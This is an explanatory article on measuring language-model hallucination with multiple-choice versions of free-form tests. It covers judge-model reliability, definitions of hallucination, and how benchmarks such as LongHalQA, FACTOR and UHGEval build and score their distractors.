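# Measuring hallucination with multiple-choice versions of free-form tests

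## What a converted test replaces, and what it asks instead

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, hallucinates when it writes something false or something that the image or document in its input does not support. Researchers measure how often this happens mainly with free-form tests and converted tests. In a free-form test, the model writes its own text, and a person or another model checks it for hallucinations. In a converted test, the model instead chooses from several ready-made sentences or answers, one of them free of hallucination, and its score is how often it picks that one. Research groups built most of the converted tests between 2021 and 2024, largely to avoid the grading that free-form tests need.

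### Finding what a model made up

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. *VELA* (2025), a work on scoring long image captions, shows one describing a photograph. The description mentions a bench and two cars parked in a courtyard, but the photograph shows no bench or cars, and someone has to notice the error.

The obvious way to check free-form answers is to have people read them. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale. Vision-language models described photographs, crowd workers marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown, and reviewers checked the marks. This produced about 104,300 usable sentences, 16,800 of them wrong. GPT-5 erred in only 6.5% of its sentences, so an annotator reads about fifteen of them to find one mistake. Strong models' mistakes also tend to be subtle, often a matter of colour or texture.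 People disagree about mistakes, too. In *PoSh* (2025), which collected human judgements of detailed image descriptions, students who compared descriptions for mistakes reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Software can do some of this work. String matching compares the model's answer with a stored one, character by character, which works for a date but fails when the same answer can be worded in many ways. Answer matching allows for different wordings by giving a language model the reference answer and having it check only whether the written answer means the same. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue that recent models do this about as well as people. But they restrict the claim to questions with a single correct answer, and they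 name summarisation among the tasks where the method does not fit. Photo descriptions have the same problem, because a courtyard can be described well in many ways and no reference text lists everything a true description could mention.

A converted test replaces the judge model, a language model that grades another model's text, usually without a reference answer. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024) left one out of *LongHalQA*, their converted test for vision-language models, citing cost and randomness.

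Newer judges still vary from run to run. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same version of the judge at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed between win, loss and tie on 21.2% of the prompts from one run to another. These changes mostly cancelled out because similar numbers went in each direction (56 one way and 49 the other between the first two runs). Yorke's judge was picking the better answer rather than checking for hallucinations, so the exact figure may differ for hallucination tests.

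*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes a measure of faithfulness to sources. Over ten repeated runs with GPT-4o mini as judge, the uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the full range of scores across models, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. A judge like this can therefore separate good models from bad ones, but is unreliable for deciding which of two similar models hallucinates less. Changing the judge makes a bigger difference than rerunning it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% consistency within a judge and 76% agreement between different judges.

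Averaging over many runs doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. GPT-4o gave the description with the nonexistent bench and cars a score of 0.9. Saito and colleagues used their labelled sentences to test judges more systematically. Their measure amounts to the chance that a judge scores a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one, so guessing would get 50%. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 79.8% across the models that had written the descriptions, but only 54.2% on its own descriptions. Part of that drop is because Gemini's descriptions were harder to judge, since no judge got above 62.2% on them, but the same study found that other judges favoured their own output too. Judges also gave higher scores to sentences from early in a description than to later ones, whether or not they were correct, even though they saw each sentence alone with nothing to show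 its position.

*HALP* (2026), however, reports a far better result. Its GPT-4 judge, which labelled the hallucinations of vision-language models, matched the consensus of three expert annotators on 97% of 200 examples. But raw agreement overstates a judge's ability when hallucinations are rare. In four of the subject areas *HALP* lists, the hallucination rate is below 8%, so a judge that never reported a hallucination would still be right there more than 90% of the time. The 200 examples were a stratified sample, which may have reduced this effect.

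### False against what?

A grader can check the photograph to see whether there was a bench, but in other cases, whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on what the grader checks it against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model reads a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

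The term "hallucination" is confusing because its meaning has widened over time. Around 2019, machine translation researchers used it for a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any detail that the document did not support, whether or not the detail was true. Once people began asking models questions without giving them a document, it came to cover false statements as well. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls a conflict with world knowledge a factuality hallucination and a departure from the supplied material a faithfulness hallucination.

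Liu and colleagues combine both in one definition. It uses a reference $W$, which may be a document, an image or the real world, and a policy $P$ for which source takes precedence when two conflict. A function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ marks each claim $c$ in the response to an input $x$ as true, false or unknown, and the response contains a hallucination if at least one claim is marked false. One of their examples is a news report in which a company, TechCorp, misses analysts' expectations with revenue of 2.1 billion dollars. When the task is to summarize the report, the report is the reference, and a summary in which TechCorp beats expectations contains a hallucination. When the question is who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the reference is the real world, and "Haruki Murakami" is a hallucination because Jon Fosse won.

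Both kinds can go into a multiple-choice item. A builder could show the TechCorp report and the opening of a summary ("TechCorp reported revenue of 2.1 billion dollars"), then offer two ways to finish the sentence, one where the company misses expectations and one where it beats them. The opening is the prefix, the text given to the model up to the point where it must continue. Each option for what comes next is a continuation. A wrong option, such as the one where TechCorp beats expectations, is a distractor. The Nobel question needs no prefix, only a list of Fosse, Murakami and perhaps two other novelists.

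A converted test can score a model against a reference that the model doesn't see. In *UHGEval* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2023), Chinese language models continued the opening lines of news articles, and then GPT-4 and human checkers compared the continuations with the original articles. A model taking the test sees the opening and the candidate continuations but not the rest of the article, so it has to rely on what it remembers of the news from 2015 to 2017.

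The definitions differ on claims that a source neither supports nor contradicts. The older work on summarisation counts these as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues would mark them unknown, and Saito and colleagues left such sentences out of their results. A converted test can mostly avoid this disagreement because its builder can choose distractors that plainly contradict the source.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factual error. It defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. Under this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date, not hallucinating. But if a document wrongly says the 2024 Games were in Cape Town, and a user asks where they took place according to the document, a model that answers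 "Paris" is hallucinating, even though the Games were in Paris. The distinction is useful for someone trying to fix a model, because more recent training data would fix the first problem but not the second. It is harder to apply in a test, because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on (*HalluLens* assumes that the training data includes Wikipedia). A converted test that checks answers against the world marks "Tokyo" wrong without distinguishing outdated answers from hallucinations.

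### Writing an answer and picking one out

Chandak and colleagues express the difference between the two kinds of test in symbols. Let $S$ be the set of all texts a model could write, and $A_Q$ the subset that correctly answers a question $Q$. In a free-form test, the model gets $Q$ and writes a response $R$, and the grader decides whether $R \in A_Q$. For hallucination, $Q$ can be "describe this photograph" and $A_Q$ every description without an invented detail. In a converted test, the model gets $Q$, one member $a$ of $A_Q$, and a few distractors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from outside $A_Q$, and it scores a point if it returns $a$.

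This makes grading trivial, because only one of the many right answers is on the list. But it also changes the model's task from producing a member of $A_Q$ to distinguishing one member from $n$ particular non-members. A good score on this new task does not in itself measure how a model writes. Anyone who wants to use it that way has to show that the two scores correlate across models that have taken both tests.

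It isn't obvious which task is harder. Chandak and colleagues compare them by imagining perfect solvers. A perfect verifier, which can tell whether any answer is right, can do every multiple-choice item by checking each option and returning the one that passes. A perfect chooser can't replace a verifier, because it relies on one of the options being right. Choosing is therefore easier than verifying. Writing has no fixed place in this order. If exactly one answer is right, a perfect writer can also verify, by writing that answer and comparing. A verifier that had to write would need to try texts one after another. If it drew them at random from $S$, it would need $|S|/|A_Q|$ attempts on average. No model writes like that, but the formula shows that finding a right answer gets easier as the number of right answers grows.

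A photo can be described correctly in a great many ways. A model that cannot count the plates on a table can write "some plates" and still give an answer in $A_Q$. It can't do that when an item makes it choose between four plates and five, as one in *LongHalQA* partly does. A converted score can therefore be too low, because the list forces the model to commit to a detail it would have left vague. The score can also be too high if the model recognises an answer, or reaches it by elimination, that it would never have written correctly.

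Qiu and colleagues defend their format by comparing it to normal generation, in which they say a model produces several possible outputs and selects the best. On this view, a multiple-choice item starts at the selection step. The comparison seems loose, because a language model ordinarily builds its text a word or a fragment of a word at a time, without drafting whole alternatives. The candidates in *LongHalQA* also come from GPT-4V, so the model under test might never have produced any of them.

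### Three forms of question

Test builders have used the multiple-choice format for quite different questions, all of which can be illustrated with the TechCorp report. In a yes/no question, the model is given the report and a finished summary and must say whether the summary contains an error. In a continuation question, it is given the report and a prefix and must choose the continuation that is free of hallucination. In an answer question, it must choose, say, what the chief executive blamed for the shortfall from a list that includes supply chain disruptions in Southeast Asia and several other causes.

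In a yes/no question, the model verifies text that someone else wrote, with no hint about where an error might be. A tendency to agree can also easily distort the results. In the 2024 runs of *LongHalQA*, nine of the ten models answered that the text matched the image for more than 95% of the long image descriptions, when only about 37% of those descriptions were free of errors. The same test has a version with one "yes" option and three "no" options, each with a different reason. This version is laid out like a continuation question, but the model still has to find an error in finished text.

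Continuation questions are the closest to writing, because the options take the place of the sentence the model would write next. Answer questions test whether the model knows one particular fact, or can find it in the text provided, and the distractor may be just a name.

Liang and colleagues tested eleven models from 2023 on the same news material, using yes/no questions (discriminative evaluation) and continuation questions (selective evaluation). Seven of the models did better at choosing a continuation than at judging a single one, as expected from the argument about verifiers. But the margins were mostly small, and every score in both forms was between 43% and 61%, not far from chance.

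Liang and colleagues also rank free generation as the least demanding task. Chandak and colleagues found otherwise on exam and mathematics questions, where models chose the right option much more often than they could write the right answer, and where writing was about as hard as verifying. Both could be right, because a news opening has many acceptable continuations, while an exam question usually has one answer. But Liang and colleagues scored the written continuations by keyword matches, word overlap and similarity to the original article, which gives no accuracy figure to compare with those for the other two tasks. They therefore did not measure the ranking, though their argument for it, based on what each task requires, is plausible for news.

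## Making continuation questions from text with a known error

A continuation question needs a prefix without mistakes, one correct next sentence and several wrong ones. Once someone has found a mistake in a model-written text, most of these parts already exist. Everything before the mistake can be the prefix, the mistaken sentence is a distractor, and its correction is the right answer. Qiu and colleagues built *LongHalQA* this way in October 2024, using a pipeline called LongHallGen that relied mainly on GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time.

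### From a photograph to four options

They took images from the validation sets of two public collections, Visual Genome and Objects365, because models were less likely to have trained on the validation sets. They then used the collections' annotations and GroundingDINO, a program that locates named objects in an image, to remove simple scenes and rare objects. This left about 1,200 images of complex scenes.

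GPT-4V then wrote three kinds of text about the images: single sentences about particular objects (14 words on average), one-paragraph descriptions of a whole image (130 words), and conversations in which a user asks about the image and an assistant answers (189 words). Qiu and colleagues instructed it to describe only what it could determine confidently, but 394 of 500 image descriptions (78.8%) contained at least one error, as did 82.4% of conversations. The figure for conversations is harder to interpret because GPT-4V was also instructed, in the same prompt, to write a version with a deliberate error, and Qiu and colleagues don't specify which version they counted.

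Finding the errors took three steps. First, GPT-4V compared every sentence with the image twice, to reduce randomness. GroundingDINO then searched the image for the objects that the text mentioned, and GPT-4V checked the text again using those results. Finally, people revised the list of errors and explanations, which was the only step that involved humans. Qiu and colleagues describe this step as optional for anyone who reuses the pipeline.

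A description with several errors would make a poor question, since the prefix might contain one of them. GPT-4V therefore picked up to three errors from each flawed text and, for each one, wrote a version that kept that error and corrected all the others. When the check had found no errors, GPT-4V edited one into the text. Some of the known errors are therefore GPT-4V's unintentional mistakes, and others are errors it added on request. The published counts don't separate the two.

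To make the question itself, GPT-4V received a text with one error, the wrong sentence and an explanation of what was wrong with it. It copied out everything before that sentence as the prefix and then gave four options:

- the original wrong sentence
- the corrected sentence, which is the right answer
- the corrected sentence with a different error edited into it
- a newly written sentence that follows on from the prefix and contains an error

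One of the published items is about a table set for a meal. A user asks what is on the table, and the assistant's reply begins by mentioning "blue and yellow patterned plates". That sentence ends the prefix. The options for what comes next are, in slightly shortened form:

- A. four such plates, each with a different arrangement of food
- B. four such plates, all empty
- C. five such plates for salads, placed around the table
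- D. five plates in total, all with various types of food

Suppose the photograph shows four patterned plates with different food on each. Then A is the corrected sentence, and B would be the edited version, with the right count but the wrong contents. C could be GPT-4V's original miscount and D the newly written error, or the other way round. A model can't pick A just by counting, because B has the same count, or just by noticing food, because D mentions food too.

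The item also depends on the word "such". Options A, B and C count only the blue and yellow plates, while D counts every plate on the table. If there were a fifth, plain plate with food on it, A and D could both be true. Qiu and colleagues present the item as a test of consistency with both the earlier text and the image. This is reasonable, since real descriptions contain this kind of error, but items of this kind could easily end up with two right answers.

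The finished set has 6,485 questions, of which 4,346 ask whether a text matches its image and the rest are continuation questions. Qiu and colleagues report 2,139 continuation questions in their table and 2,149 in their text. Only 2,139 fits the total, so 2,149 is probably a typo. Of the continuation questions, 869 are about image descriptions and 1,270 are about conversations. The single-sentence object descriptions appear only in the matching task because they have no earlier text to use as a prefix.

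Qiu and colleagues sorted the errors into twelve types. In the matching task, 818 of the 2,690 texts with an error mention an object that isn't there or make another error about whether an object exists. The next most common errors are wrong attributes such as shape or pattern (394), wrong numbers (306) and wrong colours (298). Locations, states (such as what a person is doing), the meaning of text and signs, and relationships between objects account for between 152 and 207 errors each. The setting, background, time of day and weather account for only 136 in total, too few to give weather, for example, a separate score.

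### What the continuation form avoids

The models' tendency to answer yes in the yes/no version of the matching task is a good argument for continuation questions. GPT-4o answered yes for 97% of the long image descriptions, and its accuracy was 37.9%, about one percentage point better than a program that always answers yes. These figures imply that it caught only about 3 or 4 of every 100 descriptions that contained an error.

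GPT-4o did much better on short texts. On single-sentence object descriptions, 47% of which were correct, it answered yes 58% of the time and was 74% accurate. Its worse results on long texts may be partly due to the question. A long description with one wrong detail is still mostly right, and "does this match the image?" doesn't specify how much has to be right for a yes. Qiu and colleagues attribute the result to models' limited ability to recognise hallucinations in long texts. That may also be true, but a yes/no score doesn't show whether a model missed the error or detected it but treated it as too minor to matter.

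Other test builders have dealt with the preference for "yes" by changing the scoring. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, describe several of these methods. MME, a general test of vision-language models, has yes/no questions in pairs and includes a score based on the pairs. PhD, a hallucination test, calculates how often the model is right when the answer is yes ($R_{\text{yes}}$) and how often it is right when the answer is no ($R_{\text{no}}$), and combines them as

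$$F = \frac{2 \, R_{\text{yes}} \, R_{\text{no}}}{R_{\text{yes}} + R_{\text{no}}}$$

A model that always answers yes has $R_{\text{no}} = 0$ and so scores zero. GPT-4o's answers on the long descriptions would score about 7%, which summarizes them far more accurately than 37.9%. The formula exposes the bias but doesn't show what the model would have detected if it had checked more critically.

A continuation question has no "yes" option for the model to overuse. It also makes the error easier to find, because the options are known to differ and the model has to check only one sentence instead of a whole paragraph. GPT-4o chose the right continuation for 51% of the image descriptions, where guessing would get 25%, so it could detect a fair number of the details it had missed in the yes/no version. Part of the improvement comes from the easier search, though, not only from removing the bias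 toward "yes".

The table gives the 2024 scores for all ten models, with each model's share of "yes" answers on the long descriptions for comparison. The overall continuation score is the plain average of the two columns before it.

| Model | Continuation: image descriptions | Continuation: conversations | Continuation: overall | "Yes" to long descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 59.38% | 63.62% | 61.50% | 95.84% |
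| GPT-4o | 50.97% | 61.33% | 56.15% | 97.03% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 53.16% | 58.90% | 56.03% | 98.10% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 47.18% | 53.54% | 50.36% | 99.78% |
| MiniCPM-V2-2B | 44.07% | 48.43% | 46.25% | 99.85% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 39.47% | 47.32% | 43.40% | 99.56% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.53% | 43.62% | 37.58% | 99.71% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 33.14% | 40.00% | 36.57% | 100.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.80% | 39.37% | 36.08% | 99.93% |
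| Fuyu-8B | 23.25% | 24.09% | 23.67% | 78.79% |

These models are all out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the scores show that continuation questions could separate models that the yes/no version could not. Nine models had yes/no accuracies between 36.6% and 40.1% on the long descriptions, while their continuation scores on descriptions ranged from 31.5% to 59.4%. The tenth, Fuyu-8B, had the highest yes/no accuracy on these texts (43.3%) because it answered "no" more often, but it did no better than guessing on continuation questions.

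With about 2,100 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is roughly one percentage point, so small gaps in the table mean little, and GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.6-34B are tied. More surprisingly, two models with 2 billion parameters beat several that were three to six times larger. Qiu and colleagues credit high-resolution image input and, for these two models, reinforcement learning aimed at reducing hallucination. They may be right, but the models differ in many other ways, and no experiment in *LongHalQA* isolates either factor.

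### Whose mistakes to use

Anyone building a similar test has to decide where the wrong sentences come from. In *LongHalQA*, at least two of the three distractors in every item are errors that GPT-4V was asked to write. The third is the original wrong sentence, which can be a genuine mistake only if the source text already contained errors.

This matters because planted errors seem to be much easier to spot. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,000 long image descriptions and paid annotators to correct them. They then made a second set by planting errors in the corrected texts. Models had to mark the exact words that were wrong. Qwen3.5-397B found the largest share of wrong words in both sets, 16% of the real ones and 70% of the planted ones. Differences in the types of error in each set don't fully explain the gap, because it also appears within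 single types. The same model found 22% of the real colour errors and 79% of the planted ones, and for spatial relations 14% and 69%.

Wang and colleagues had tried to make the planted errors hard by removing every one that GPT-5.2 could identify from the altered description without the image. The remaining errors were still far easier than the mistakes that Gemini had made unprompted. One likely reason is that a strong model's real mistakes are those it failed to catch, whereas a planted error only has to be false.

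Marking words in a 200-word description is a different task from choosing between four sentences, so the gap may not be the same size here. But if it runs in the same direction, many *LongHalQA* items may in effect be a choice between GPT-4V's original sentence and its correction. A model that always rejected both planted errors and then guessed would score 50%, which is about what Qwen2-VL-2B got. Qiu and colleagues don't report which distractors the models chose when they were wrong. Recording the origin of each option would take a test builder almost no effort and would make it possible to check this.

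Real mistakes are still easy to collect from newer models if the images are difficult enough. In Wang and colleagues' set, 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions of nature photographs contained an error, compared with 41% for charts, 68% for screenshots of software, 88% for film frames and 90% for film posters. The errors for film frames and posters were mostly about where things were in relation to each other, while those for charts and screenshots were mostly misread text. In *LongHalQA*, the largest group is about whether objects exist. A set of distractors therefore goes out of date as models change, because a newer model may have stopped making those mistakes while making others that the test doesn't include.

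Qiu and colleagues thought the length of GPT-4V's texts was a major cause of its many errors. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, suggest that the risk comes from a model relying more and more on its earlier text to stay coherent, rather than from length itself. If so, someone who wants to write hard questions should look for prefixes that make a wrong detail sound natural. A longer prefix would help only to the extent that it does this.

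### One model as the only writer

The correct answers and distractors in *LongHalQA* all come from GPT-4V, so a model can't find the right option just by recognising a different author's style. But relying on GPT-4V for every option may make the test unfair to some models or too easy for others.

In other kinds of test, mostly machine translation, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that tests generated by a language model favour that model. Each model ranked itself first, against the consensus of the others. The paper traced this to the model both writing the test material and grading the answers, two sources of bias that reinforced each other. A converted test has no grader, so only the writing could introduce this bias. *Silencer* (2025) reports that some models generally score too low on tests written by language models, so the distortion doesn't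 always favour the model being tested.

Hallucinations may also produce the opposite of favouritism. A model closely related to GPT-4V may be prone to the same mistakes and find the wrong sentence convincing, while an unrelated model notices the error. The judging results from Saito and colleagues partly fit this, since Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge overall but barely beat guessing on its own descriptions. In *DetailVerifyBench*, however, every model struggled to find Gemini 3 Pro's errors. Gemini itself found 10% of the wrong words, more than GPT-5.4 (9%) but less than Qwen3.5-397B.

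GPT-4o, the closest relative of GPT-4V among the ten models, came joint second on the continuation questions. Qiu and colleagues take this as a hint that GPT models may be able to correct their own hallucinations. But all the distractors came from one model, so the test can't show whether GPT-4o would have done better or worse with distractors from another company's model. A better test would collect mistakes from several models and compare each model's score on its own family's mistakes with its score on the rest. Saito and colleagues collected descriptions from several models, but they used them to test judges, not to make continuation questions.

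### How much checking by hand

In Qiu and colleagues' pipeline, people revised the list of errors, and GPT-4V then wrote the correction, the new errors and the final options. Qiu and colleagues report no human check of the finished questions. An item can be flawed because the "corrected" sentence is still false, a new "error" happens to be true, or the prefix contains a mistake that the earlier check missed. In the first two cases, a model may lose the point because it interpreted the photograph correctly.

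How often this happened in *LongHalQA* is unknown, but similar work gives some idea. Chen and colleagues report that human checking found a 5% error rate in CIEM, a set of yes/no questions that GPT-3.5 wrote from existing image annotations. Those questions were probably easier to get right, because people had already recorded what was in the images and yes/no questions have no distractors.

In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rated four-option questions from 1 to 5 for confidence that only one option was right. People then checked 2,400 of the questions and found that 95% of those rated 5 were correct, compared with 84% of those rated 4 and only 51% of those rated 1 or 2. So a model can pick out the questions that most need human review, but it can't replace that review. Zhang and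 colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite low-rated questions for up to three rounds, and they checked the uncertain ones by hand for their final test.

Their work also bears on *LongHalQA*'s use of one prompt to produce all the options. On MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, four models averaged 41.8% with the original human-written distractors. They averaged 46.0% with distractors from a simple conversion by GPT-4o, which made the questions a little too easy, and 40.7% when GPT-4o proposed distractors for several types of mistake, criticised them and selected the hardest.

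Hand checking the items becomes more important as models improve. A few faulty items hardly mattered in 2024, when the best model scored 61.5%. But if 5% of the items had the wrong answer marked as correct, a model that always saw the image correctly would score about 95%, and differences between models near that level would partly reflect mistakes in the test. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Measuring the Measurers* that some hallucination tests for vision-language models disagree with human evaluation or give different results when repeated.

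Full human correction isn't especially expensive. Wang and colleagues paid an annotation company 17 yuan for each description with errors and 12 yuan for each one without, or about 15,000 yuan (a little over 2,000 US dollars) for all 1,000. The annotators had to keep Gemini's sentence structure and wording wherever they could, so that comparing the two versions would show exactly which words were wrong. They checked each other's work, and any batch that scored below 97% in the final inspection went back for revision.

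### Later tests

Chen and colleagues called *LongHalQA*'s use of multiple choice a promising direction, but the later tests closest to it keep only parts of its method. Several kept the long descriptions but went back to having models judge whether they contain errors. R²-HalBench, from *Seeing is Believing* (2025), does this with descriptions of varying length and covers errors about objects, attributes and relations. *DetailVerifyBench* requires models to locate the errors. Both test whether a model can check finished text, which is useful for finding good judges.

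*VidHal* (Choong, 2026) also uses prewritten options. Each video has captions with different amounts of hallucination, and a model must order them from least to most hallucinated. A ranking gives more information than a single choice because confusing the two best captions is a smaller mistake than putting the worst one first. However, the builder must know which of two wrong captions is more wrong, whereas for *LongHalQA* the builder only needs to know which sentence is right.

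Rebuilding *LongHalQA* with current material will require a different model to write the text, because OpenAI was already phasing out GPT-4V by mid-2025, according to *Curing Semantic Drift* (2025), a work on reducing hallucination in vision-language models. The existing questions still work, but new ones from another model would not be directly comparable. *DetailVerifyBench* would be a good starting point, because it has 1,724 marked errors from Gemini 3 Pro, each with a human correction. Cutting a corrected description just before the place where one of these errors occurred gives a clean prefix. The model's real error can then be a wrong option and the human correction the right answer, so the builder would only have to add the remaining distractors.

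## Making choices from trusted text and from existing question sets

Qiu and colleagues started from a mistake and worked back to the correct sentence. Another approach is to start from a sentence already known to be true, for instance from an encyclopedia, and write false versions of it. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) did this in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, with a method called FACTOR, because they wanted to choose which facts a test covers. A free-form test covers only the facts the model mentions, which tend to be common ones, so rare facts hardly get tested.

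### FACTOR: editing true sentences

The method takes one sentence from each document, leaving out headlines and anything shorter than ten words. That sentence is the correct continuation, and all the text before it is the prefix. In one example, the prefix is about a man named Donne, who became the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. The correct continuation is "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985."

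InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, then wrote the false versions. It had separate instructions for five types of error, which Muhlgay and colleagues took from earlier research on mistakes in summaries:

- **Entity**, a wrong person or thing: Donne became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1985.
- **Predicate**, a wrong action: he declined the position of Chief Justice.
- **Circumstance**, a wrong time, place or manner: he became Chief Justice in 1987.
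- **Coreference**, a pronoun that refers to the wrong person: "her term" and "she" replace "his term" and "he".
- **Link**, a wrong connection between events: he became Chief Justice before completing his term.

Some types of error can only be added to certain sentences, so simple language tools first checked each sentence for a pronoun, a date or a linking word such as "before". InstructGPT also had to state each edit ("his" to "her") before writing the new sentence, which encouraged minimal changes. With larger changes, a model being tested could pick the true sentence by its style.

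Some of the edited sentences were still true, and others were clumsy. To remove the true ones, Muhlgay and colleagues used an inference model, a program that estimates how likely one text is to contradict another. The model compared each edited sentence with the original, both preceded by the end of the prefix, and they kept edits with a contradiction probability above 0.6. They chose this threshold by labelling 40 samples by hand, and 96% of the edits that passed were real contradictions. But the threshold discarded 87.5% of the coreference errors, so they lowered it to 0.3 for those, which still discarded 75%.

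GPT-2 Small, an early language model, checked for clumsy wording. Let $c^+$ be the original sentence, $c$ an edited version, $p$ the probability that GPT-2 Small gives to a sentence, and $|c|$ the sentence's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The edited version passed if

$$\frac{\log p(c)}{|c|} > \frac{\log p(c^+)}{|c^+|} - 0.2$$

With natural logarithms, this means the false sentence's tokens could be about 18% less probable on average than those of the true one. There is no upper limit, so a false sentence can sound more natural than the true one. This check was less reliable, with a precision of 78% on the hand-labelled samples. Finally, the method picked three of the remaining sentences, with different types of error where possible.

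Muhlgay and colleagues made 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from Reuters news and 236 from ExpertQA, a collection of specialist questions with long answers. They checked 954 of the false sentences by hand. About 98% contained a false claim and between 94% and 97% were fluent, but only 84% to 87% were self-consistent. For example, someone who has never heard of a couple can still reject a sentence in which they marry in 2010 and divorce in 2009.

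These rates are for single sentences, and each item has three. If the faults are independent, around 7% of the Wikipedia items have a "wrong" option that isn't false, and about a third have one that contradicts itself. In the Wikipedia sample, 43% of the errors were about entities and only 8% were about coreference or links, so the overall score depends very little on whether a model can follow pronouns or the order of events.

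The prefix about Donne doesn't show whether he became Chief Justice in 1985 or 1987, so a model must have learned the date elsewhere. It gets the point if it gives the true sentence the highest probability per token. Muhlgay and colleagues used text that was not in the training data of the models they tested, so those models couldn't recognise the wording. This protection probably no longer holds for newer models, which may well have trained on the text, since all of it dates from 2023 or earlier. The method is automatic, though, so someone could run it again on recent documents. It works best on text where nearly every sentence states a fact, and they wrote the instructions to InstructGPT with Wikipedia in mind.

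### Faithful and unfaithful summaries

FACTOR tests factual knowledge. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Factual Inconsistency Benchmark, which instead tests faithfulness to a document. Each item has a news article and two summaries, one faithful and one not. A model gets the point if it gives the faithful summary a higher score, based on the probability it assigns to the summary's words.

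Many of the human-written summaries that came with the articles were unfaithful. Tam and colleagues had to edit about 90% of the summaries they used as right answers from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries, and about 30% of those from CNN/DM, which comes from CNN and the Daily Mail. The usual problem was a true detail that the article didn't contain. For example, one summary mentions a fall from Peveril Point. Calling the place a cliff would make the summary unfaithful, even though it is technically a cliff, because the article doesn't establish that.

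The unfaithful summaries came from 22 summarisation models, and people had marked them as unfaithful. This gave 3,124 pairs from 500 XSum articles and 457 pairs from 96 CNN/DM articles.

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, preferred the faithful summary in 72.4% of the XSum pairs but only 9.6% of the CNN/DM pairs. The unfaithful CNN/DM summaries consist of sentences copied from the article, which can mislead without the surrounding text. To test whether the copying mattered, Tam and colleagues replaced the unfaithful summaries with faithful ones from the same kinds of model. On XSum, where both summaries were in new words, the tested models chose each about half the time, as they should when both are faithful. On CNN/DM, they still preferred the copied text to the human-written summary, so the 9.6% mostly reflects a preference for copied sentences and can't be read as a hallucination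 rate.

Anyone building a multiple-choice test could use this control, which only requires some correct texts from the source that supplied the distractors. A preference far from 50% suggests that the options differ in something besides truth.

Tam and colleagues also tried artificial mistakes. One method hid most of the names and other entities in a summary and had a model fill the gaps. The resulting mistakes were too easy to detect, with models preferring the faithful summary 85% to 100% of the time. Another method, FactCC, swapped names, dates or numbers, or negated a verb. On XSum, these mistakes were about as hard as the real ones for BLOOM, but easier for several other models. Planted errors are therefore not always easier than natural ones, although they were much easier in Wang and colleagues' work on image descriptions.

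A test whose distractors all come from one model is likely to be unfair to that model, at least when the choices are scored by probability. In another experiment, Tam and colleagues had the XSum summarisation models score each other's unfaithful summaries as well as their own, and the models generally did worst on their own. This is expected with probability-based scoring, because a model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability.

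### Two ways to continue a news story

Liang and colleagues also wanted natural mistakes, so they had five models continue their news openings without further instructions. From each group of five continuations, they kept the three most fluent, then chose the one whose keywords had the fewest matches in the real article. This favoured continuations that read well but were likely to be wrong.

Nine annotators with journalism degrees then checked the 8,314 continuations that GPT-4 had flagged and kept 5,141. They removed the rest, more than a third, because they could not confirm a hallucination or because the text was unsuitable, for instance when it repeated the opening.

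Each item pairs the hallucinated text with the sentence that really came next. The model also sees three worked examples with explanations. One is about a basketball team, and its wrong continuation quotes a head coach who does not exist.

Other items are less clear. One opens with the Chinese province of Jiangsu announcing consumers' 100 favourite green foods. The real article continues with 61 companies signing an integrity pact, while the hallucinated version says Jiangsu is one of the country's most developed provinces for green food production. GPT-4 rejected this claim because it found no evidence for it, but that doesn't make it false. Nobody could guess the 61 companies from the opening, so it may be sensible for a model to choose the vague statement about Jiangsu. Models writing freely often produce claims like this one, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

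The mistakes also came mostly from Baichuan models, which supplied two-thirds of the items because Liang and colleagues at first used no others. When they recalculated the scores with equal numbers of items from each of the five models, most scores rose. The November 2023 version of GPT-4, for example, went from 60.4% to 65.3%. They conclude that the imbalance hardly matters, because few models changed places. That is reasonable for the ranking, but a five-point shift is larger than most gaps between neighbouring models.

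### Questions with several right options

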